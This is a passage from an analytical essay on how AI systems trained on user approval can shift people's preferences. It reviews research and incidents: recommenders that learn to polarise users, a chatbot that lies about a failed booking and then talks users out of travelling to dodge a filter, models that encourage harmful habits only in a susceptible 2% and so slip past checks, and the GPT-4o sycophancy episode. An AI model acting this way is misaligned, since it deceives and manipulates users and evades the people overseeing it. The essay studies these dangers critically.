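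An incentive of this kind can exist without affecting a system that looks only one step ahead. Krueger and colleagues called such an incentive hidden, and showed that changing the training method can reveal it. In one test, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a whole point at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never do this, and their standard short-sighted learners almost never did. But when they trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the learners often began to make the sacrifice. This happened even though each learner was still short-sighted, because the selection favoured those benefiting from earlier sacrifices.

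The same selection had a similar effect in a toy news recommender. It made predictions more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users both changed faster, and the audience typically ended up as a single type of user. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection caused more change than equally accurate ones that had not. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so they showed only that selection can amplify them. They proposed rotating learners between groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

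Companies make a similar selection when they test several versions of a product and keep the one that brings users back most often. This can favour versions that influence users, even if the companies trained every version only on immediate reactions.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines *user tampering* in a way that separates deliberate influence from side effects. A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. The definition doesn't require a view about which preferences are good, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because nobody can retrain a commercial system on people it cannot influence.

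In their simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more attached to their own side, an assumption loosely based on research into social media. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one then reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 recommendations remain, the recommender still gains clicks overall if the right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by more than 1.5 percentage points. If only one remains, the increase must exceed 30 points. So the further ahead a system plans, the less it has to influence a user to gain clicks overall.

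The trained recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying whether a user was left-wing or right-wing, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the rest showing what the now more partisan user wanted. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training. It did not use it on centrists, because in this simulation nothing it showed them changed their preferences.

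The manipulative strategy earned only slightly more clicks than a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system kept arriving at the manipulative strategy, because their training method is guaranteed to approach the highest-scoring policy even when its advantage is slight.

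### The susceptible two per cent

A recommender has to work with articles that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot can write a message for one person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small language models that already had ordinary safety training and trained them further in four settings. The training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, it made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

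- *Therapy-style conversations.* Users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to give it.
- *Booking a trip.* The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to do something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
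- *Political questions.* The model learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

These changes appeared within a few rounds. In the first and last settings, the model mostly learned to tell people what they already wanted to hear, in single-exchange conversations. Such pandering need not change anyone's preferences. The advice setting comes closer to preference shaping, because the model influenced what undecided users did. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful course always enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly.

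At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users preferred sound advice and a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits. The descriptions of this minority suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could also recognise them from other cues when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

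The model could earn approval from both groups by treating them differently, without compromising between them. This also makes the harm hard to find. When 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of those users. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

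Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they barely reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

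Of these experimental results, the last is the closest to the pause button. A user who has lost interest in the trip will never discover that the booking failed, and so will not complain. The filter had removed the crude way of avoiding a bad rating but left the option of changing what the user wanted.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. An overseer could not use these stated good intentions to tell a system that helps people from one that exploits them.

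The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. If real people never rewarded such replies, models would not learn to give them, though the 2% result means that only a few people would need to reward them. The main experiments also ran for only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, the harm did not clearly increase, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The study therefore provides little evidence about influence that builds up over months, which is how the administrator's citizens lost interest in voting.

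### Hearts and thumbs in real products

Companies have since trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Meta with the heart that users can attach to a chatbot's message. They trained one model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then trained the chatbot to score highly on that prediction, helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million user prompts for each.

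The version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them. Users attach hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the rate rose from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

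The goodbyes show that approval is an imperfect measure of lasting demand, because a system rewarded for keeping people in conversation probably wouldn't have learned to end it. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with loyalty. New users whose first-day reactions had a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who like a chatbot from the start will tend both to give hearts and to come back, so the figure does not show that earning more hearts creates loyalty. The experiment also didn't measure whether users' opinions or wishes changed.

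On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

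Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after two days of monitoring that included feedback from users. Users' reactions therefore helped to cause the problem, and may also have helped to expose it once far more people had tried the update.

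According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, one version of the update became the favourite in trials because users came back more often. If so, the company was selecting for lasting demand as well as for thumbs-up ratings, which is close to what worried Krueger and colleagues. But the update cannot explain everything. The investigation itself, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that the company's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

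In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help where people enjoy flattery today and regret it next month, but it may not help where the system changes their preferences. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalised system that planned furthest ahead moved users furthest from their original tastes, and its users were the most satisfied when judged by the tastes they ended up with. Measuring long-term satisfaction protects people only if satisfaction is not simply judged by whatever preferences the product has produced.

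Personalisation could make this harder to notice, because each user would drift in a different direction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a system that gradually turns its own objectives into its users' wishes while appearing to serve them. The paper warns about this pattern but does not report it as a finding. The 7.49 in the simulation reflects the same pattern.

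Usage figures can't yet show whether chatbots trained on users' approval change what those users want. In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o altogether, some users protested that its successor was colder. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the old model every day, which it estimated at about 100,000 people. These users may have found in GPT-4o something they had always wanted, or they may have come to want it by using the model. To find out which, researchers would have needed to record what these users wanted before they started, and to follow similar people who never used GPT-4o.

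## Bob and the conspiracy feed: is there an uninfluenced baseline?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model influence by comparing life with an AI system to life without it. In one example, an imaginary user named Bob wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows them to him, he starts to believe them and wants more, but if it stops, he goes back to how he was before.

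Models of learning systems usually have a single reward function, which scores every step by the same standard. In this model, the reward function *R*_θ depends on θ, Bob's state of mind, which includes his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions may change θ as well as the world. Each *R*_θ scores every step, including steps where Bob is in a different state of mind, so Bob can have an opinion now on what the AI should do if he ever becomes a believer.

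| Who gives the rating | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at first | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at that step. Recommenders trained to collect clicks over a long period do roughly this. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step, when he still dislikes them, and 100 at each later step:

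−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200.

Over two steps that comes to 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so the AI leaves Bob alone. Over three steps it comes to 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the AI turns him into a believer.

A stronger initial dislike only postpones this. If Bob rated the first exposure at −10,000, his later ratings would outweigh it from the 113th step. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case where the change is permanent, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if a person's long-run average rating is higher after it than it could be without it.

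Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait pleases readers immediately but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click keeps serving it, while one that plans further ahead stops.

Adding up the ratings assumes that Bob uses the same scale before and after he becomes a believer, and nothing in the model guarantees that. A defender of the sum might say that if Bob dreaded becoming a believer, his first rating should be low enough to outweigh all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his own ratings, and the two could go on adjusting their ratings to outweigh each other's forever.

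### Eight ways to keep score

Designers therefore have to choose whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, using several examples. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike life as a poet.

| Whose ratings count | What the AI does with Bob | What the AI does with Derek |
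|---|---|---|
| His own at each step, added up | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone |
| His own at the next step only | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer supplied | Makes him a poet |
| His own at the end | Makes him a believer | Makes him a poet, but stops at the last step |
| His own at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
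| His own at each step, but the AI may not alter how his mind develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Those of one chosen state of mind | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Those of every state of mind he could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Judging influence by a person's final preferences gives the AI the most freedom to influence people. The AI would make Bob a believer even if there were only one step, because the Bob who looks back on that step rates it at 100. With Derek, the AI stops at the last step so that the ambitious Derek is the one who looks back, and he approves of the years as a poet. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the way chatbots are usually trained, in which people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

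Judging the AI's influence by Bob's initial desires protects him only because he began by disliking conspiracy theories. If he had begun as a believer, the AI would keep him one, and would win him back if he changed his mind. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial wishes could encourage unhealthy thinking that he would otherwise have questioned. This standard also doesn't stop the AI from changing people. Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, so the AI makes him one, which gives him a state of mind in which he rates his life at −10 at every step.

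A standard based on the preferences people would have had without the AI lets them grow up and change their minds. But Derek would have kept his ambition, so the result for him is the same. A stricter version, which forbids the AI to alter how a person's mind develops, protects both men. It would also rule out most of what good tutors and therapists do, since their work is to change how people think.

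Designers could instead pick one state of mind, such as Bob's when he is calm and fully informed, and always defer to it. This works well if they pick the right one, but it is hard to know which one that is.

The last standard gives a veto to every version of Bob that the AI could produce. The AI may act only if each version would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version of Bob without making it worse for another. No version of Bob then has reason to wish that the system didn't exist. But the more ways a person could change, the more vetoes there are, and often only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that an AI following such a standard would probably do nothing in most real situations.

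Even the veto can allow harm. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two than one, so the AI is allowed to frighten him. But he is now anxious and still short of his target, and he rates his situation at −5, down from −1. No version of him vetoes the anxiety because each rates the AI's actions by his own standard, and none directly rates the change from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model.

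### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her, she works out, feels energetic and is glad of it. She then wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and won't want it to.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energetic, she rates them at −100 and 100. The two cases are then mathematically identical, so a standard that uses only the model can't allow the trainer to nudge Diana while forbidding the feed to make Bob a believer.

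Many people would want to protect Bob and nudge Diana. Some would disagree about Diana, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone. But anyone who treats the two differently needs information that the ratings don't contain.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever collect everything that matters. They may be too pessimistic, because some of the missing facts are easy to name. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer, exercise is good for her, and the theories that Bob comes to believe are false. Evidence about consent and truth might reveal these facts, though more data on what people like would not.

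### What would Bob have wanted anyway?

People change without any help from AI. If Bob becomes a believer, the feed may be responsible, or he may have been listening to his cousin. To call something influence, we have to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the AI's policy with one that always does nothing. The AI influences Bob if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the AI's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction),

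where each side gives the probabilities of the different courses his state of mind might take. They call the course under inaction the *natural reward evolution*. The definition covers accidental and beneficial influence as well as manipulation.

It is hard to say what inaction would be for a real feed. Social media researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological feeds, random posts, a different recommender and no platform, and their results can depend on which comparison they choose. If Bob's cousin posts a conspiracy theory every hour, a chronological feed may show Bob more of them than a ranked one, so the ranked feed would seem to protect him. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues define inaction as showing the news that a feed based on readers' votes would show, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

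The problem grows when AI supplies most of what people read. If Bob alone gives up his feed, he still reads articles that AI helped to write and talks to friends who have their own feeds. In one experiment before the 2018 American elections, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a few weeks. Kanwal and Tran report that the participants consumed less news, became less polarised and felt better. That comparison is useful, but it measures life without Facebook while most people around the participants still used it, and nobody can run the experiment in which a whole society gives it up.

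Some preferences also have no earlier version to go back to. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that once millions of people write with AI, it starts to matter ethically whether a person wrote a text, a question that hardly arose before. In the society with the annual vote, the administrator helped form every preference held by citizens born under it.

Parents, schools and advertisers had already shaped Bob's preferences before he opened the feed, sometimes deliberately. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. A system that had to leave the preferences of Nussbaum's brick-kiln worker on their existing course could not tell her that women need not be shut out of promotion if hearing this would change her mind.

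Even a careful survey of what people want may help create the answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second. Which bet they prefer depends on the question. A large body of evidence like this suggests that people often construct a preference when they need one rather than recall an existing one.

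Bob may still have a baseline. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories is strong, so a record of it from before he used the feed would be good evidence of his baseline. Someone who had never thought about conspiracy theories would have much less to record.

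A comparison can also be informative when its baseline isn't free of influence. A company could give a random group of users a feed that isn't trained on their reactions, then see how far everyone else's opinions moved away from theirs. That would measure how the training affected people's opinions, but not what they would have wanted in a world without feeds.

### Limits on how far a system may move people

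Kanwal and Tran propose to limit influence without banning it. Designers choose a reference policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They then measure the gap between the average preferences that each policy would produce at time *t*,

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ under the system, average θ under the reference policy),

where *d* is some measure of distance. The system must keep the gap below a fixed limit at every step, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period within a budget.

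Suppose Bob's belief in conspiracy theories is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and would stay there under the reference policy. The gap between his belief and that baseline is limited to 5 points in any week, with a budget of 100 points for the year. A feed could move him to 15 in the first week and hold him there for 20 weeks. Because the gap counts again every week, this would use up the budget, and the feed would then have to let him return to 10.

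The weekly limit is meant to slow change, but the formula restricts how far Bob moves rather than how fast. The feed may move him 5 points overnight, but not 6 points over thirty years. Similarly, if a tutor's influence were measured against no teaching at all, the tutor could never take a pupil further than the limit, however gradually. Measuring against a human tutor avoids this, but only because it allows as much influence as a human tutor would have.

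Averages can also hide large effects. If a feed were equally likely to leave Bob at 0 or 20, his average would stay at 10 and the gap would be zero. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this would still be influence, because the definition compares whole ranges of outcomes.

The proposal still has a practical advantage, since people can notice that a system is changing opinions a lot without first deciding which opinions are good. But it depends entirely on the baseline and who picks it. If a company measures each new feed against the one before, small shifts can add up, just as small losses can under Turner's tolerance for them.

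### Asking people afterwards

Another approach is to drop the baseline and ask people whether they are glad of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it steered would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to think.

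Becoming a parent can change a person's values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative. In such cases the test becomes circular, because the nudge helps produce the values by which people judge it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) illustrates this with two people whom the government nudges into adopting a child. The numbers represent how much each of them values the two lives.

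| | Before: life without a child | Before: life as a parent | After adopting: life without a child | After adopting: life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

The happy parent didn't want a child but is delighted afterwards, so the nudge passes the test. It seems wrong for a government to overrule people's wishes because it can count on those wishes changing. One remedy is to require approval both before and after. But the unhappy parent approves both times, because they always value parenthood slightly more than childlessness, and ends up with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120.

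Pettigrew suggests that people should decide by a weighted average of what their present and future selves value. With three-quarters of the weight on the present, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for the happy parent, and having no child scores 12. For the unhappy parent, parenthood scores 99 and having no child scores 120. The revised test therefore rejects the second nudge but allows the first, which had seemed a clear case of overreach.

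With the same weights, the feed would fail the test, since ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50, which is less than 10. But if the feed made Bob a fanatic who rated conspiracy theories at 1,000, the average would be 175, and the feed would pass. The more completely a system converts people, the better it does on this test. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That would exclude the values of some fanatics, but not those of someone who has merely become content.

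For some choices, people would be happy whichever way they went. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that in such cases people's approval can't settle which way the law should steer them. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, raised a similar difficulty about people who had no preference until a nudge gave them one. Many of the administrator's citizens are in that position. They would probably say they are glad of the administrator's influence, and might have said the same about a different government that had brought them up to want something else.

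Kanwal and Tran's constraints include later approval, meaning that a system must not leave people regretting what happened. This is a reasonable minimum because regret is a warning sign even when approval proves little.

### How the change came about

People sometimes set out to change what they value. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she senses that classical music has a value she can't yet appreciate. Her present tastes can't fully justify the effort, but Callard thinks it can still be rational, because the student already partly grasps the value she is working towards. If an AI tutor helps her, her tastes will move far from where they would have been without it. A rule that requires the tutor to keep her tastes close to that baseline would treat its success as a violation.

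Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, therefore looks at how values change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. She compares several people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening to it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. A third gradually becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about jazz.

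All three end up with the same taste. Ammann's provisional test is how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it, not whether the taste is a good one. The listener passes, the cult member fails, and the recommender's user falls somewhere between, because nobody forced them to watch but they didn't set out to change either.

We can apply the test without knowing what anyone would have wanted without the influence, and if Diana chose her trainer, it can distinguish her from Bob. But the ability to stop has the same loophole as an option-preservation mandate. Bob can close the feed at any time, but once he is a believer he won't want to. For the test to protect him, he must also keep hearing things that might make him want to stop.

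In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems represent what people's values are for and how those values support one another. A ranking of preferences doesn't record why someone puts work before family, so it can't distinguish ambition from social pressure. Representing people's reasons could help distinguish a considered change from drift or manipulation. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. It may also work poorly for Bob, because believers in conspiracy theories tend to have many reasons for their beliefs, and the feed can supply more.

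A further constraint from Kanwal and Tran deals with Bob more directly. It concerns the factual beliefs on which people's preferences depend, and requires that

E[error in the belief at the next step] ≤ error in the belief now.

Here the test is whether Bob's beliefs fit the evidence, not whether he would have held them without the feed. If the conspiracy theories are false, the feed must not lead him to believe them, however much he would enjoy believing them. The trainer may still nudge Diana, as long as it doesn't mislead her about exercise.

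The constraint covers only factual errors, so a system could still shape what people want through true but carefully selected stories. Someone other than the system also has to measure the errors.

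## Beijing students and the uncensored internet: access without demand

Bob can close his feed at any time and read something else, but this helps him only if he wants to. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied a similar situation among university students in Beijing. From 2015 to 2017, they gave students a free way around China's internet censorship and recorded which foreign websites the students visited. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they report that free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news, but access combined with a few months of encouragement did, and the effect lasted.

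China's government blocks many foreign websites, including Google, the BBC and the New York Times, through a system called the Great Firewall. People could get around it with tools that were free or cost up to $25 a month, and when the experiment began no law explicitly regulated their use. Yet only about 3% of China's internet users regularly bought one.

People may go without censored information because they can't easily get it (a supply problem) or because they wouldn't look for it if they could (a demand problem). In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang said that people had long believed censorship was "just a story about the supply of information". A mandate to preserve options deals only with supply.

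### Four groups of students

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether it had 1,800 students or about 1,400. According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, 1,807 students completed the first survey. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get around the firewall, and the researchers kept surveying them for comparison. They randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups. By the last survey, 1,372 of the original 1,807 remained, which seems to be the source of the "roughly 1,400" in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University.

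| Group | Students | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | Neither access nor encouragement |
| Encouragement only | 328 | Newsletters and quizzes, but no way to open the blocked sites |
| Access only | 313 | A tool for getting around the firewall, free for 18 months |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Both |

The tool was among the best available, took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. The encouragement lasted four months. In the first two months, four newsletters introduced blocked websites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. In the next two, students could take four quizzes. They earned $2.50 per quiz for a correct answer, which they could find within minutes on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

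### What students did with the tool

Only 55% of the students given only access to the tool ever activated it. The rest were probably not just ignoring their messages, because 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Among the students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites.

Encouragement raised activation from 54.6% to 68.2%. The newsletters alone hardly affected reading, but once the quizzes began, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times. The next table shows average use after the encouragement ended, counting students who never activated the tool as zero.

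| Minutes per week | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign websites | 220 | 223 |
| New York Times | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Wikipedia | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The encouraged students spent no more time on foreign websites overall, but they spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the newspaper's website. That is a small increase, although paying subscribers in the United States spent only 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's website. The increase lasted for more than a year after the last quiz.

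When the free subscriptions ran out, Chen and Yang offered students the tool for $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged students paid, compared with less than 1% of the control group. The share likely to keep their access rises to 52% when it includes those who said they would buy a different tool. But nearly 21% of the students who received access without encouragement also intended to renew, and almost none of them had read foreign news. Some of the demand was therefore probably for Google, social media and entertainment.

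Removing the barrier gave these students a choice that most of them did not use. Quizzes worth $10 in total started a lasting change, so their lack of interest was not fixed. Fear of the authorities was probably not the main obstacle, because such small payments would be unlikely to overcome it.

The experiment excluded the 18% of students who had already found a way around the firewall, and who probably wanted uncensored access most. The result for access alone therefore applies to students who had so far passed up a cheap way to get it, and doesn't show that nobody benefits from access.

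### Belief or habit?

Nearly all the students knew that China censored the internet, but many doubted that foreign news would tell them much they didn't already know. Chen and Yang use a one-armed bandit model, in which people learn the value of an unfamiliar option only by trying it, to explain how such a belief can sustain itself.

Suppose a student values the time he spends on domestic news at 5 and expects foreign news to be worth 3, when he would actually value it at 7. He never tries it, so he never finds out that he was wrong. A paid quiz gives him a reason to read foreign news once. He then raises his estimate and keeps reading after the payments stop. This explanation works only if his first estimate was quite low, since otherwise he might have tried foreign news out of curiosity.

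Students' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much more they would learn from a foreign report after reading a domestic one fit this account. Those who already used a tool gave higher ratings at the start. Students given both access and encouragement raised their ratings during the experiment and came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. The control group still saw little value in foreign news.

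Habit could also explain why they kept reading. If reading one week makes reading the next more appealing, a few paid visits could start a routine regardless of what students thought of the newspaper. They might also rate it more highly because they had grown used to it. Chen and Yang argue that habit alone would not necessarily change beliefs in this way, but acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to separate the two explanations.

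The browsing records suggest that both played a part. The share of encouraged students who visited the New York Times regularly stayed fairly steady, which looks like habit. But they read for longer when it carried more stories that domestic outlets had left out, which habit alone would not explain. In the week in 2016 when the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, became news, their reading time was 157% above average.

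Yang concluded in the American Economic Association article that "We need to tell people where to look", but the newsletters had already done that with little effect. Students seem to have needed a reason to try foreign news, though the quizzes may have worked partly because the newsletters came first. Every encouraged student received the newsletters before the quizzes, so the experiment can't show what quizzes alone would have done.

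The experiment also shows what raised demand but doesn't explain why it had been low. Chen and Yang suggest that official campaigns about Western media bias and years without exposure to foreign news may both have contributed. They had no comparison group that had grown up without the firewall, and many people in countries with a free press ignore foreign news too. But if the bandit model is right, the administrator in the society with the annual vote could leave an independent newspaper online without losing much support, because citizens who expected to learn nothing from it would never discover otherwise.

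### What the reading changed

Chen and Yang combined survey answers into indices and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary between students. Compared with the control group, students with access and encouragement scored 0.41 higher on knowledge. They were also 0.57 more pessimistic about China's economy relative to America's, and 0.85 more critical in their political attitudes. For students with access alone, the differences were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16.

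Some of the individual changes were large:

- Out of seven questions about recent censored events, the encouraged students with access answered 0.9 more correctly. They did no worse on events that domestic media had covered.
- They were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement. Almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.
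- They predicted that China's economy would grow by 5.9% in 2017, compared with 6.8% among students who had not been reading foreign news.
- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21.1% among the others.

They were also more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change, and they discussed politics more. But they were no more likely to report protesting or voting for local representatives. The main change in their plans was towards leaving China. Information can therefore make people want change without leading them to act on it together, which replacing an administrator would require.

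These are big effects for a few minutes of reading a week. Reading the New York Times may not account for all of them, because encouraged students may have chosen different material on encrypted sites such as Facebook and Twitter, where Chen and Yang couldn't see what they read.

Students may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the group that received encouragement without access got the same newsletters and quizzes, and its knowledge, economic beliefs and political attitudes hardly differed from those of the control group. About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, but the rate was similar across groups, and the researchers could still track dropouts' visits to foreign sites.

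### Why the news did not spread

A few students reading foreign news would have been enough if they had told everyone else what they learned. Chen and Yang tested whether this happened among students in four-person dormitory rooms. When a student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was about 12 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Some stories spread much further, such as the Panama Papers. Among students without access and encouragement, 56% answered the question about that story correctly if none of their roommates had received both, compared with 78% if one roommate had.

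People who haven't heard of an event can't ask about it, so the informed roommate has to raise the subject. That may feel risky, and informed students also tended to assume that others already knew. But an earlier study at Harvard found that politically neutral information spread at a similar rate, about 10%, so political caution may not be the main reason why the news spread so little.

About 75% of students who already used a tool had a roommate who also used one, compared with 27% of other students. As a result, much of what the users knew reached people who could have read it themselves.

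Chen and Yang then simulated a whole student population answering the question about the Panama Papers. At the existing level of access, about 65% would answer correctly. Free access for everyone would add only 3 points, but free access with encouragement would raise the figure to 98%. An earlier draft notes that students who guessed had a 50% chance of being right. If everyone who didn't know guessed, the share who knew the answer would rise from 30% to 36% with access alone, and to 96% with encouragement.

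The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, and it doesn't show that the firewall is unnecessary. Chen and Yang point out that the firewall makes it very hard for foreign newspapers to win over Chinese readers, so it restricts demand as well as supply. Giving fewer than a thousand students a tool to bypass the firewall does not remove that effect.

### Were the students better judges?

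Chen and Yang chose a newspaper, promoted it and paid students to visit it. This was influence by Carroll and colleagues' definition, because the students' beliefs developed differently than they otherwise would have. But leaving the students alone would have preserved beliefs they had formed under censorship, so the control group isn't an uninfluenced baseline.

The best defence of the encouragement is that it was brief and gave students another source to check against domestic media, which most still mainly relied on. They could also stop reading whenever they liked. However, the only foreign news sources they began using regularly were one newspaper and Wikipedia. If the newspaper missed something, they had few ways to notice.

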